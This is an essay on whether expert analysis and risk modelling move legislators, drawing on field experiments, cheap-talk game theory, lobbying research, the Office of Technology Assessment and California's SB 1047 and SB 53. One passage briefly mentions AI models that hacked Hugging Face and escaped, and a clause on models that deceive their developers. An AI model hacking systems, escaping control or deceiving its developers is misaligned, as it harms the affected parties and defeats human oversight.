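Camp and colleagues also describe two experiments by other researchers. In one, phone calls from an interest group had no effect on state legislators, though there was some sign that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbying a legislator's staff increased public support for an education budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner, not when they met in the capitol building. The arguments were similar in both settings, so the dinner must have added something other than information.

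These results support Segerie's view, in his argument with those who would rather fund research, that personal contact matters. They also support his worry that experts lose influence when officials start to see them as advocates. An organisation with a good risk model might do better to give it to a committee's own staff than to present it to members directly.

### Using the language of research

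Members of Congress have more staff than most state legislators and hear from many more experts, so a single briefing might matter less to them. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested a more ambitious approach in 2019 with 96 congressional offices working on child and family policy.

In the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a staff member first asks a legislator's office what it is working on and what it would like to know. The programme then picks suitable researchers from a network it has trained, arranges meetings and helps the researchers respond to requests for, say, a short brief, testimony at a hearing or comments on draft legislation. Offices in the control group received publicly available research materials but none of this help.

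Over the next six months the 96 offices introduced 2,029 measures. Crowley and colleagues classed 405 of these as dealing with children and families, and found language about research in 108 of them. About 23% more offices in the programme than in the control group introduced a bill with such language. The programme did not make offices more likely to introduce a bill on children and families.

A bill could count as using research if it cited a finding or merely called for a study. So the increase might mean that the offices had designed better policies, or only that they had asked for more reports. The outcomes did not include whether the bills became law.

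In a survey of the offices' staff, those in the programme rated research about 7% more useful for understanding issues (conceptual use). The programme made no significant difference to how much they valued research for making a specific decision (instrumental use) or defending a position they already held (symbolic use). These results fit Weiss's view of how officials use research.

Members of the same research group then tried a cheaper approach with state legislators during the COVID-19 pandemic. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, in which researchers sent 3,034 legislators on health committees up to 75 emails each over a year. Each email included a short fact sheet and an offer to answer questions. A control group of 1,016 legislators received none of the emails.

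The legislators who got the emails published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that used research language. Scott and colleagues estimate that this amounted to 789 extra posts, or about one for every four legislators over 16 months. They searched for phrases such as "data shows" and did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a post that misused a statistic to argue against masks would also have counted.

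Counting mentions of catastrophic risk in AI bills would have the same weakness, because the wording can change while the requirements stay the same.

### Adopting a policy

The best evidence that research can change what a government does comes from a second experiment by Hjort and colleagues, with 1,818 Brazilian mayors. In October and November 2016, newly elected and re-elected mayors went to Brasília for a convention organised by a national association of municipalities. The researchers randomly selected 881 of them to invite to a 45-minute session on increasing local tax revenue. The other 937 were offered only the rest of the programme.

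The session was about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An experienced Brazilian instructor explained how researchers measure a policy's effect, showed a sample letter and went through the results of several randomised trials. In a trial in Peru, simple reminders increased the share of people who paid by 10%, and letters adding that most people pay on time increased it by 20%. The mayors asked questions and took home a printed summary.

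Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had received invitations phoned the municipalities and reached at least one official in 81% of them. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were using reminders. Attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points, or about a third.

The 10.3-point figure is the estimated effect of attending, but only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. Those who did were younger and better educated than those who stayed away, and might have adopted the reminder letters anyway. The researchers therefore compared all the invited mayors with all the others, and attributed the whole difference to those who attended. Their estimate implies that an invitation raised the use of the letters by about 3.9 percentage points (0.379 × 10.3), or one more municipality for every 26 mayors invited.

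The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% range from roughly zero to 21 points. Several checks make a real effect more believable. Tax officials, who had not been at the convention, reported about the same increase as the mayors. Both groups also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work, so the information had apparently spread inside the local government. And the session made no difference to the use of online purchasing, which it had not covered.

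It is unclear how much the research results contributed. Some mayors may have adopted the letters because they learned that the idea existed, although a third of municipalities already used it. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation from the same people, without any evidence, might have worked just as well. If so, the experiment would be better evidence that advocacy changes policy than that research does.

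### Why a contested bill is different

The researchers chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. The letters also bring in money that mayors want to spend. A mayor can order them without asking a legislature, and no industry loses enough from them to campaign against them. Under these conditions, the main obstacle to a policy may be that officials don't know it works.

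Bills on frontier models meet almost none of these conditions. They impose costs on companies that can afford lobbyists, their benefits are hard to observe, and no one has tested them in six places first. They also need many people to agree. In the California Assembly, a briefing that made each of the 80 members five percentage points more likely to vote yes would add four votes on average. That would be enough to pass a bill that was three votes short of a majority, but not one that was 11 short.

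Even four votes may be an overestimate. The five-point figure is taken from Zelizer's experiment, where it applied to cosponsoring and came mostly from legislators already inclined to agree with the sponsor, who would often have voted for the bill anyway. Opponents would also give their own briefings, whereas the legislators in these experiments generally heard one new message that nobody tried to rebut.

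The mayor more closely resembles an official who can act alone, such as a governor deciding whether to sign a bill or an agency head deciding which evaluations to require. If the Brazilian result applies anywhere in AI policy, it probably applies to these officials, especially when they make technical choices that few people contest. Analysis would then be more useful for shaping the content of AI rules than for getting a law through a legislature. But a governor deciding on a contested bill faces pressure that the Brazilian mayors did not face over a reminder letter.

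None of these experiments measured whether a briefing made a bill more likely to become law. Such an experiment would be hard to design because researchers would have to assign whole bills at random, and there are too few. The Future of Privacy Forum counted 210 state AI bills for 2025, of which 9.5% succeeded. If researchers had arranged expert briefings for half of them, the briefings would have had to raise the success rate to about 24% for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. A rise from 10% to 15% would still be well worth a few meetings, but detecting it would take nearly 1,400 bills.

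Finding no effect of briefings on whether bills pass would therefore prove little, and both sides of the argument about bottlenecks could keep their views on whether briefings get laws passed. Detailed histories of particular bills are less rigorous evidence, but they are the only kind available for this question.

The experiments also provide little evidence about high-stakes subjects. Legislators might study the evidence more carefully before voting on a danger that could kill thousands of people. On the other hand, they would already have heard from party leaders, companies, journalists and constituents, so one more briefing would add less to what they knew. By contrast, none of the 579 lobbyists registered in Zelizer's state represented veterans, so a staffer's briefing on the veterans' bills could add a great deal.

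### Whether better analysis would do more

Most of these studies compare having some analysis with having little or none. People who want to fund risk models make a different claim, that legislators who already have rough estimates of the danger would act differently if they had good ones. For this to be true, legislators must be able to tell good analysis from bad and care about the difference.

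For *What policymakers want* (2026), Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos ran an experiment in November 2025 with 1,713 people in American local government. Each participant saw a series of tables comparing two imaginary programmes in housing, criminal justice or employee wellbeing, and said which, if either, they would recommend. The tables listed up to 15 features, such as the size of the effect, the research method and the cost. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one changed the chance of a recommendation.

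| Change in the programme's description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 points |
| Favourable politics instead of unfavourable | 8.9 points |
| Low cost instead of high | 5.7 points |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | 5.4 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 people in the study instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
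| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 points |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero. A focus group records a few people's opinions of a programme, which cannot show what the programme achieved. Yet the officials gave a large reported effect as much weight when it came from a focus group as from a randomised experiment. They also tended to assume that programmes with large effects had been studied more rigorously, even when the method was the same.

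How results were presented mattered more than the method behind them. Officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect if the table gave the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points or statistical units. A rise from 2% to 3% sounds more impressive as a 50% increase than as an increase of one percentage point.

These were quick choices about imaginary programmes, and they may not resemble a decision that an official has months to make. Only 0.7% of the people the researchers emailed took part, and only 2.5% of the participants held elected office. But the Brazilian officials showed a similar weakness with real studies and a small reward at stake. One study had about 11 times as many participants as another. By the usual statistical rule, the officials should have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their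 prior opinion, but Hjort and colleagues calculate that they gave it only 1.8 times as much. For another pair of studies, the ratio should have been about 38 but was 5.4.

Rigour may not persuade legislators by itself. A team that spent two years narrowing a 200-fold range for ransomware damage to a 50-fold one would have made real progress, but officials who pay little attention to sample size may not value it. A rival with a larger number and a much weaker method could make a bigger impression. Modellers who want to influence policy would also have to cover the cost of acting and whether an existing agency could do it. Spohn and colleagues compared the officials' answers with nearly 16,000 research documents and found that the documents rarely discussed cost or political context.

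Better analysis can still have an effect if someone other than the legislator judges its quality. Committee staff, budget offices and agency scientists may reject a weak study before a legislator sees it, and a bill's opponents have good reason to attack one. A sound risk model would survive this scrutiny better than a careless one, which could matter a great deal over the months a bill takes to pass. Survey experiments leave out these people, so they probably understate the value of rigour.

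Researchers could test directly whether better estimates of AI risk change what legislators do. They could brief some legislative offices with today's rough estimates and others with a much better estimate of the same danger, keeping the length, messenger and headline number the same. They could then record which offices cosponsored bills and what changes they proposed. If the two groups behaved alike, funders would have good reason to doubt that giving legislators better estimates directly would produce more legislation.

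## Who brings analysis into a legislature

### Advice from an interested expert

That experiment would keep the messenger the same, but legislators usually get their analysis from people who want a particular result. A safety group wants stricter AI rules than most legislators would choose, and an AI company wants looser ones. Both may know far more about the danger than the legislator, who has to decide how much of what they say to believe.

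Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information can pass between an expert and a decision-maker who want different things. The simplest version of their model appears in lecture notes from MIT, Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*. The truth is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here it can stand for how strict a law the danger justifies. The expert knows θ and the legislator doesn't. The expert makes a claim that costs nothing and that the legislator cannot check, and the legislator then chooses a law of strictness a. Each of them loses the square of the distance from their preferred outcome:

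Legislator's loss = (a − θ)²

Expert's loss = (a − θ − b)²

The legislator wants a law that matches the danger, and the expert wants one that is stricter by b. The legislator knows the size of this bias.

Suppose b is 0.1 and the legislator believes any figure the expert gives. An expert who knows the truth is 0.5 will then report 0.6 and get the law they want. A legislator who expects this will subtract 0.1, so the expert will report 0.7, and the legislator will subtract more. The legislator therefore can't rely on any exact figure the expert gives.

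A rough claim can still be believable. Suppose the expert says only whether the truth is below or above some cut-off t. The legislator responds with the middle of the range, which is t/2 for "below" and (1 + t)/2 for "above". An expert who knows that the truth is exactly t must be indifferent between these two laws, because otherwise experts near the cut-off would lie. Their preferred law, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

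t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b

When b is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the legislator chooses a law of 0.15 if the expert says the danger is low or 0.65 if the expert says it is high. If the truth is 0.2, the expert wants a law of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so they say the danger is low. If the truth is 0.4, they want 0.5, which is closer to 0.65, so they say it is high. The expert would not gain by lying in either case. When b reaches 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero and the expert can no longer convey any information to the legislator.

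Less biased experts can make finer distinctions. Each range must be 4b wider than the one below it, which limits how many fit between 0 and 1.

| Expert's bias (b) | Ranges the expert can credibly tell apart | Reduction in the legislator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3, divided at 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2, divided at 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2, divided at 0.1 | 27% |
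| 0.25 or more | None | 0% |

The last column compares the best possible communication with no communication. Even a crude "high" or "low" from a moderately biased expert helps the legislator a good deal. But the legislator can always ignore the expert entirely.

The expert in this model already knows the truth exactly, so greater precision would not help. A risk modeller with a bias of 0.1 could spend years narrowing an estimate and still convince the legislator only that the danger is above 0.3. This limit disappears if others can check the estimate. An expert with proof can give the exact figure, and the legislator can treat a lack of proof as a sign that the figure would not have helped the expert's case. In SaferAI's ransomware model, an outsider can check some of the recorded ransom payments and repeat the hacking tests, but cannot check a specialist's judgement about how many criminals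 AI will attract. A sceptical legislator may find an evaluation that committee staff could rerun more useful than a narrower range based on private judgement.

A legislator can also ask someone whose bias is equal and opposite to the safety group's, such as an AI company that wants a law looser by 0.1. On its own, the company can say only whether the truth is above or below 0.7. If the legislator asks both separately, one stable result is that the safety group reveals whether the truth is above 0.2 and the company reveals whether it is above 0.8. The legislator's expected loss then falls by 77%, compared with 63% for either alone. Krishna and Morgan (1999) also compare one adviser with two in *A Model of Expertise*, and find that a single expert withholds substantial information.

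In principle, a legislator could get two experts to reveal everything they know by asking both for the exact figure and, if they disagreed, choosing a law that both would hate. But legislators can't easily threaten to pass a law that nobody wants.

These results hold only if the legislator knows which way the expert leans. Anthropic's leaning was unclear when it warned about Claude Mythos, because the warning also advertised the model.

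Experts can be more credible when they compare options. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants to sell one of them and doesn't mind which. The buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains nothing by lying. This raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds and leaves both buyer and seller better off. A safety group that always wants more regulation might likewise be believed when it says that screening DNA orders would prevent more harm than another measure, but only if it would be equally satisfied with either.

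### Committees as a source of expertise

Legislatures also create their own experts by dividing members into committees. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) ask why a chamber would give up its right to amend a committee's bill, as the US House often does. In their model, a committee decides whether to spend effort learning what a policy would do and then proposes a bill.

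If the chamber can freely amend a committee's bill, it will use what it learns from the bill to move the policy back towards its own preference. The committee therefore reveals little and often doesn't study the subject at all. If the chamber must choose between the committee's bill and existing law, the committee has more influence and more reason to study the subject. The chamber may then get a bill that is closer to the committee's preference but better informed. Gilligan and Krehbiel find that the chamber benefits from giving up its right to amend unless the two disagree very strongly or expertise is too hard to acquire.

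The evidence broadly supports them. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which people playing committee members gave useful information even when biased, and this improved the legislature's decisions. Ambrus, Sándor and You (2012), in *Testing an informational theory of legislation*, found that the House was less likely to protect a bill from amendment when its sponsor held more extreme views. There were many exceptions, though, and party leaders have other reasons to block amendments.

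If the theory is right, members will learn about AI when they expect to control what happens to AI bills. Congress currently divides that control among many committees. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January 2027, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. A panel that could only hold hearings would give its members much less reason to become experts than one that could write bills.

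### Lobbying as free labour

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, and interest groups give most of their campaign money to allies too. This is odd if lobbyists are trying to change minds or buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains that legislators care about many issues and have little time for any of them. A lobbyist specialises in one issue and can give an ally free help with it, such as policy analysis, draft amendments, speeches, and news of how other members plan to vote.

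A hypothetical example shows why lobbyists choose to help allies. A legislator's office has 40 hours of staff time a week and always spends a tenth of its available time on AI, which is four hours. A lobbyist has eight hours a week to offer. If the lobbyist takes over eight hours of the office's work, the office has the equivalent of 48 hours and spends 4.8 of them on AI, so 7.2 of the lobbyist's eight hours go to other issues.

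Suppose the lobbyist instead offers two hours of help for every hour the staff spend on AI. The staff still spend four hours and the lobbyist adds eight, the same as before, for a total of 12 hours of work on AI. Hall and Deardorff argue that most lobbying resembles this matching arrangement, because only the legislator can introduce a bill or negotiate with colleagues. An office that spends no time on AI gives the lobbyist nothing to match, and a legislator who opposes the lobbyist's cause would use the help against it or discard it.

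Other researchers have found that lobbyists approach undecided legislators as well as allies, and Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to persuade. But their theory fits the experiment with veterans' bills, in which briefings mostly affected legislators who already tended to support the sponsor.

A sympathetic legislator may need someone to turn a risk estimate into a definition of "catastrophic risk" at short notice, or to answer a company's objection during a hearing. They probably don't need a better estimate of the danger to want a law, so risk modellers may be offering the wrong kind of help. Help with drafting and hearings would let supporters write more and better bills, but it would do little directly to win over opponents, which is the harder part of passing a contested bill.

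The theory also explains why legislators meet groups that have no money or voters to offer. Think tanks and charities can supply useful work, and legislators often consider their research more credible than a company's. But companies can supply much more of this work. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. These totals cover every subject the companies lobby on.

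### Congress's own experts

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a now-closed office that provided technical analysis without lobbying for anyone. It studied subjects from acid rain to missile defence. *The OTA Legacy*, which the office itself produced, contrasts its longer and more technical studies with the work of two larger agencies that also serve Congress. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers members' questions quickly, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) mainly evaluates existing programmes.

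In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half called OTA very useful and nobody called it not useful, according to The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*. A 1993 study by two think tanks, one conservative and one more liberal, found that both parties considered OTA highly credible. These opinions don't show how often its reports changed a law.

Two years later Congress stopped funding OTA, which saved $22 million a year. The new Republican majority wanted to cut the legislature's own staff, and the Los Angeles Times' *Congress’ Own ‘Think Tank’ Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) describes a debate over whether OTA duplicated studies available elsewhere. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that the Senate voted 54 to 45 to set aside an amendment to save the office. OTA closed that September with a full-time staff of 143, according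 to a notice from the Office of Technology Assessment (1996).

In a 1993 report, OTA estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax released over Washington in the right weather could kill up to three million people. After someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, lawmakers cited the report at a hearing on biological weapons, by which time OTA had closed. The threat already had their attention, and they used the estimate to understand it. This is a rare documented case of legislators using an estimate of mass harm, and it supports Kingdon's view that analysis has to be ready before the opportunity arrives.

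Other agencies have only partly replaced OTA. OTA produced nearly 750 assessments and other papers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 (Sargent 2020, *The Office of Technology Assessment*). It then opened a science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. An outside review in 2019 recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The review is weak evidence against reviving OTA because, according to CRS, the reviewers did not assess that option.

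Individual offices remain short of people who understand AI. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him because their boss wants to "do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. He says the shortage is worst among Republicans. His foundation trains conservative staff in AI policy, so he has a stake in the issue, but the shortage is easy to explain because AI companies pay far more than Congress can. The companies fill the gap with their own briefings.

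On 29 October 2026 five representatives, including the California Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to revive OTA under a new name. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes several features that would help legislators of both parties trust the office. Members from both parties and both chambers would oversee it, and it would publish how many requests it completed for each party. Any member could ask for help with a bill and get an answer within 14 days. This help would be more like the free labour lobbyists provide than OTA's long studies were.

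The office could also borrow scientists from industry for up to a year. The bill calls for safeguards against conflicts of interest, which the office would need because a borrowed expert may expect to return to the company whose products they assess.

Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses. This one specifies no funding, and the most recent request was for $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent the same amount on lobbying in 2025, and it is about a sixth of OTA's last budget in 2019 dollars. An office of this size looks cheap to a donor or legislator comparing improvements per dollar. But OTA's closure shows that a good reputation with both parties may not be enough to keep such an office open.

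### Citations and meetings

Legislators' citations suggest that the two parties rarely use the same research. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), matched 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents to the scientific papers they cited. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents contained an average of 196 more citations in the next two-year Congress. Because citations rose within the same committees, differences in the subjects that committees cover cannot explain the whole gap.

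The gap doesn't prove that Republicans use less evidence of every kind. Many of the documents are hearing transcripts and witness statements, so the citations partly reflect whom the majority chose to invite. Scientists are also mostly Democrats, and may study questions that interest Democratic politicians more. Trust probably matters too. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, and found that 96% of the Democrats at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of the Republicans.

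A follow-up study counted the papers that both sides had cited, including citations by think tanks with a clear political leaning. Northwestern's *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare* (2026) gives the share as 6.7%. This figure overstates the divide, because many papers receive only one citation and so cannot have been cited by both sides. Furnas and colleagues had allowed for this in their earlier work by looking only at papers with at least two citations. In Congress, both parties had cited 31% of these papers, compared with about 59% expected if party made no difference.

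The parties often look at different effects of the same policy. In two think-tank reports on the minimum wage, the left-leaning report cited research on who gains and loses income, while the right-leaning report cited research on jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both. The parties could easily split in a similar way over AI, with one side citing estimates of catastrophic harm and the other citing the cost of regulation or the race with China. Even an excellent risk model would then address only the first side's concerns.

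Shared citations were more common in economics and health care than in climate policy or questions of race and gender. Nearly 70% of the shared papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 55% of the rest. A new AI risk model is unlikely to be that highly cited when a bill comes up, though it helps that the parties have not fully divided over AI.

In 2023, when negotiators settled most of the EU's AI Act, 84 of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI were with industry, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The count doesn't show what officials learned or whom they believed. Companies also have information that regulators need, and a business that buys AI systems may want different rules from one that sells them. But where companies share a bias, officials who meet mostly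 with industry have few chances to check what they hear against an opposing account.

### Where legislators say research counts

Legislators say the influence of research depends heavily on the kind of issue. In an article for the psychologists' society SPSP, Karen and Bret Bogenschneider describe interviews that began with 123 state legislators in Indiana and Wisconsin, who named 32 colleagues as especially good at using research. The researchers added 13 others, such as governors and heads of lobbying firms.

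They said research had little influence on moral questions such as abortion, on arguments about the proper size of government, or on bills inspired by a personal tragedy. It had more influence on new problems and on technical matters where the parties had no fixed position. One Republican, who worked on property tax assessment, estimated that technical matters make up about 80% of the policy agenda. Research was also more useful in committee, before members had taken a public position. Members of the minority party relied on it more because they had fewer other ways to win.

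Legislators may exaggerate how much they use research when a researcher asks, and the 32 nominees were chosen because they used it unusually well. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which issues research can influence than of how often it changes a vote.

The legislators judged research mostly by its source, especially the source's reputation for being reliable and nonpartisan. They paid less attention to its methods, as did the local officials who gave a focus group as much weight as a randomised experiment. Judging research by its source is sensible for someone who can't check the methods, because an adviser with little bias can credibly tell them more. Legislators also need research that the opponents they negotiate with will accept, and many of those interviewed said such research was hard to find.

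An AI bill raises both ideological and technical questions. Whether the government should restrain AI companies at all depends partly on views about the proper role of government, and a risk model may change few minds on it. Neither party has a traditional view on technical questions such as how to count the computation used in fine-tuning or which evaluations a developer must run.

But the Republican who described technical issues also said that evidence matters there partly because no big campaign contributor cares about the result. That is often true of property tax assessment but not of frontier AI, where companies and their investors have put tens of millions of dollars into elections. A developer whose next model would fall just above a proposed compute threshold will send its own experts to the committee, and it can afford to send more than a university or a safety group can.

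## Coalitions and vetoes: frontier AI bills in California, New York and Illinois

The experts who testify on a frontier AI bill usually belong to larger alliances. In the late 1980s the political scientist Paul Sabatier began writing about advocacy coalitions, lasting groups of officials, interest groups, researchers and journalists who share beliefs and work for the same policy. He argued that members hold some beliefs firmly, such as how far government should restrain business, and others loosely, such as which test a regulator should use. New evidence mostly changes the loosely held beliefs, which fits what state legislators said about where research influences decisions. But as Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff point out in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, coalitions on a new subject are still forming. Their members may therefore change sides more easily.

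One person can block a bill even when a strong coalition supports it. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the law can change. Adding veto players, or moving their preferences further apart, leaves fewer changes that all of them prefer to the existing law.

Suppose the strictness of an AI law runs from 0, meaning no law, to 10. The legislature's ideal is 8 and the governor's is 3, and each prefers whichever outcome is closer to their own ideal. The governor will sign anything below 6, because 0 and 6 are equally far from 3. A legislature that knows this will pass a bill just under 6, since the governor would veto an 8. If new evidence moved the governor's ideal from 3 to 4, the limit would rise from 6 to 8. But if another actor with a veto had an ideal of 1, nothing above 2 could pass, even if the evidence persuaded the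 governor.

### SB 1047 and the governor's request for evidence

SB 1047, which Scott Wiener wrote and California's legislature passed in 2024, was stricter than Governor Newsom would sign. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that came next, SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to have a safety plan, protection against cyberattacks and a way to shut the whole system down. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

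Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors, and companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. A new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the bill's scope. If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computation used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computation, the maximum would have been $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offence.

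Nobel laureates, Hollywood actors and some AI developers supported the bill, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Its opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the trade group Chamber of Progress. They warned that its liability rules would stifle small companies and claimed, misleadingly in Transformer's view, that developers could go to jail if other people misused their products. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, also opposed the bill.

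Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether people used a model in high-risk settings. He also refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

Taken literally, Newsom's request was for research on how quickly AI's abilities are growing and where they are heading. Veto players rarely name missing analysis as a reason for refusing a bill, so what he did once he had some is a fairly good test of whether the lack of analysis had been the obstacle.

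### The working group and SB 53

Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a group of experts. The group published its final report in June 2025. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the group's methods as empirical research, historical case studies and modelling. One of the cases was the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The group concluded from this case that governments should make AI companies disclose their own risk assessments.

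It also advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with a search engine. Risk modellers calculate something similar when they compare expected harm with and without AI. But the recommendations the committee quotes mostly concern disclosure, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside evaluation, and a legislator could accept all of them without estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

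The committee relied on demonstrations to explain the danger. In one, MIT students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In another, researchers altered a drug-design system to seek out toxic molecules, and it generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons within six hours.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began as a measure on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the state Senate passed it in that form by 37 votes to 0. After the report appeared, he added duties for AI developers. In July the committee strengthened them, again following the report. Legislators cut the bill back shortly before the final votes in September.

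| | SB 1047 | Working group's advice | SB 53 before the cuts | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned | Disclose risks and safeguards | Developer explains its decision | Large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Required | Independent evaluation | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Company size | No revenue test | Avoid general tests of company size | Over $100 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million for the main duties |
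| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Within 15 days, including any theft of a model | Within 15 days, but a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury |
| Updating the scope | State board | Be able to change both the numbers and what they measure | Attorney general changes the definition | Technology department advises the legislature |
| Whistleblowers | Employees | Consider protecting more kinds of report | Employees and contractors | Employees who deal with safety risks |

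The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 13 ways legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and barred cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models. The main change that widened the law was a lower casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk.

Some of the narrowing affects the harms that risk modellers study. Under the July text, a catastrophe could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which might have included a long ransomware campaign. The final law counts only single incidents. The July text also made a loss of control reportable if it damaged property, while the final law requires death or injury. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 injured nobody, so their escape would not have counted under the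 final loss-of-control clause. Another clause, on models that deceive their developers, might have covered it.

More than 50 organisations registered support for SB 53, including trade unions, parents' groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic. Nine opposed it or demanded changes, among them the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade group for technology companies. The smaller side still won most of the late changes, so the number of groups in a coalition is a poor guide to its influence.

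OpenAI was on neither list. In August it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets state officials recognise federal rules only if those rules are at least as strict.

### Whether the report changed minds or gave cover

If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he lacked evidence, the evidence should have shaped the law he later signed, even in ways companies disliked. If he mainly wanted to justify a weaker bill, that law should contain only the recommendations that put little burden on companies.

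The audit requirement is the clearest test of the experts' influence, because they had endorsed independent evaluation and the bill's opponents wanted the requirement removed. Legislators removed it. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although the report had suggested that governments might protect a wider range of disclosures. The remaining requirements were mostly to publish information. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

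Two of the objections in Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 apply equally well to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 has the same compute threshold, and its main duties apply only to companies with large revenues. Its requirements depend no more on where people use a model than SB 1047's did.

Transformer describes the experts' recommendations as mostly mirroring the policies in SB 1047, which Newsom had just vetoed, even though Li had opposed that bill. But their report hardly discussed legal liability, which companies had fought hardest. Newsom had other reasons to sign the second bill. Polls suggested that most Democrats in California did not trust AI developers to regulate themselves, and he was a possible presidential candidate. He also needed donations from the technology industry, according to Jim Steyer, founder of the children's media group Common Sense Media.

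There is reasonable evidence that the report affected the bill's content. Wiener added the disclosure duties after the report was published, and the committee put audits into the bill because the experts favoured outside assessment. Both sides then quoted the report in their letters, Anthropic for its principle of "trust but verify" and the trade groups for its warning that small companies can also build dangerous models. Newsom's office also credited the report in its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

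Most likely, the report supplied the bill's list of subjects and a respectable reason for Newsom to reconsider, while bargaining determined how strong each provision would be. Newsom's use of the report looks largely symbolic, and the committee's use of it in July looks instrumental. Nobody has published Newsom's private discussions, so he may have been more open to persuasion than the final text suggests.

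The political cover the report provided was still valuable to people who wanted a law. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had left California without a frontier AI law, and without the report he might have vetoed a second bill. But this gives little reason to think that a more rigorous report would have produced a stronger law, because legislators dropped advice the experts had already given them. On the day SB 53 was signed, the group's three leaders said that it "moves us towards" their principles of trust and verification, and they were right to be cautious because most of the verification had been removed.

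### New York's second version

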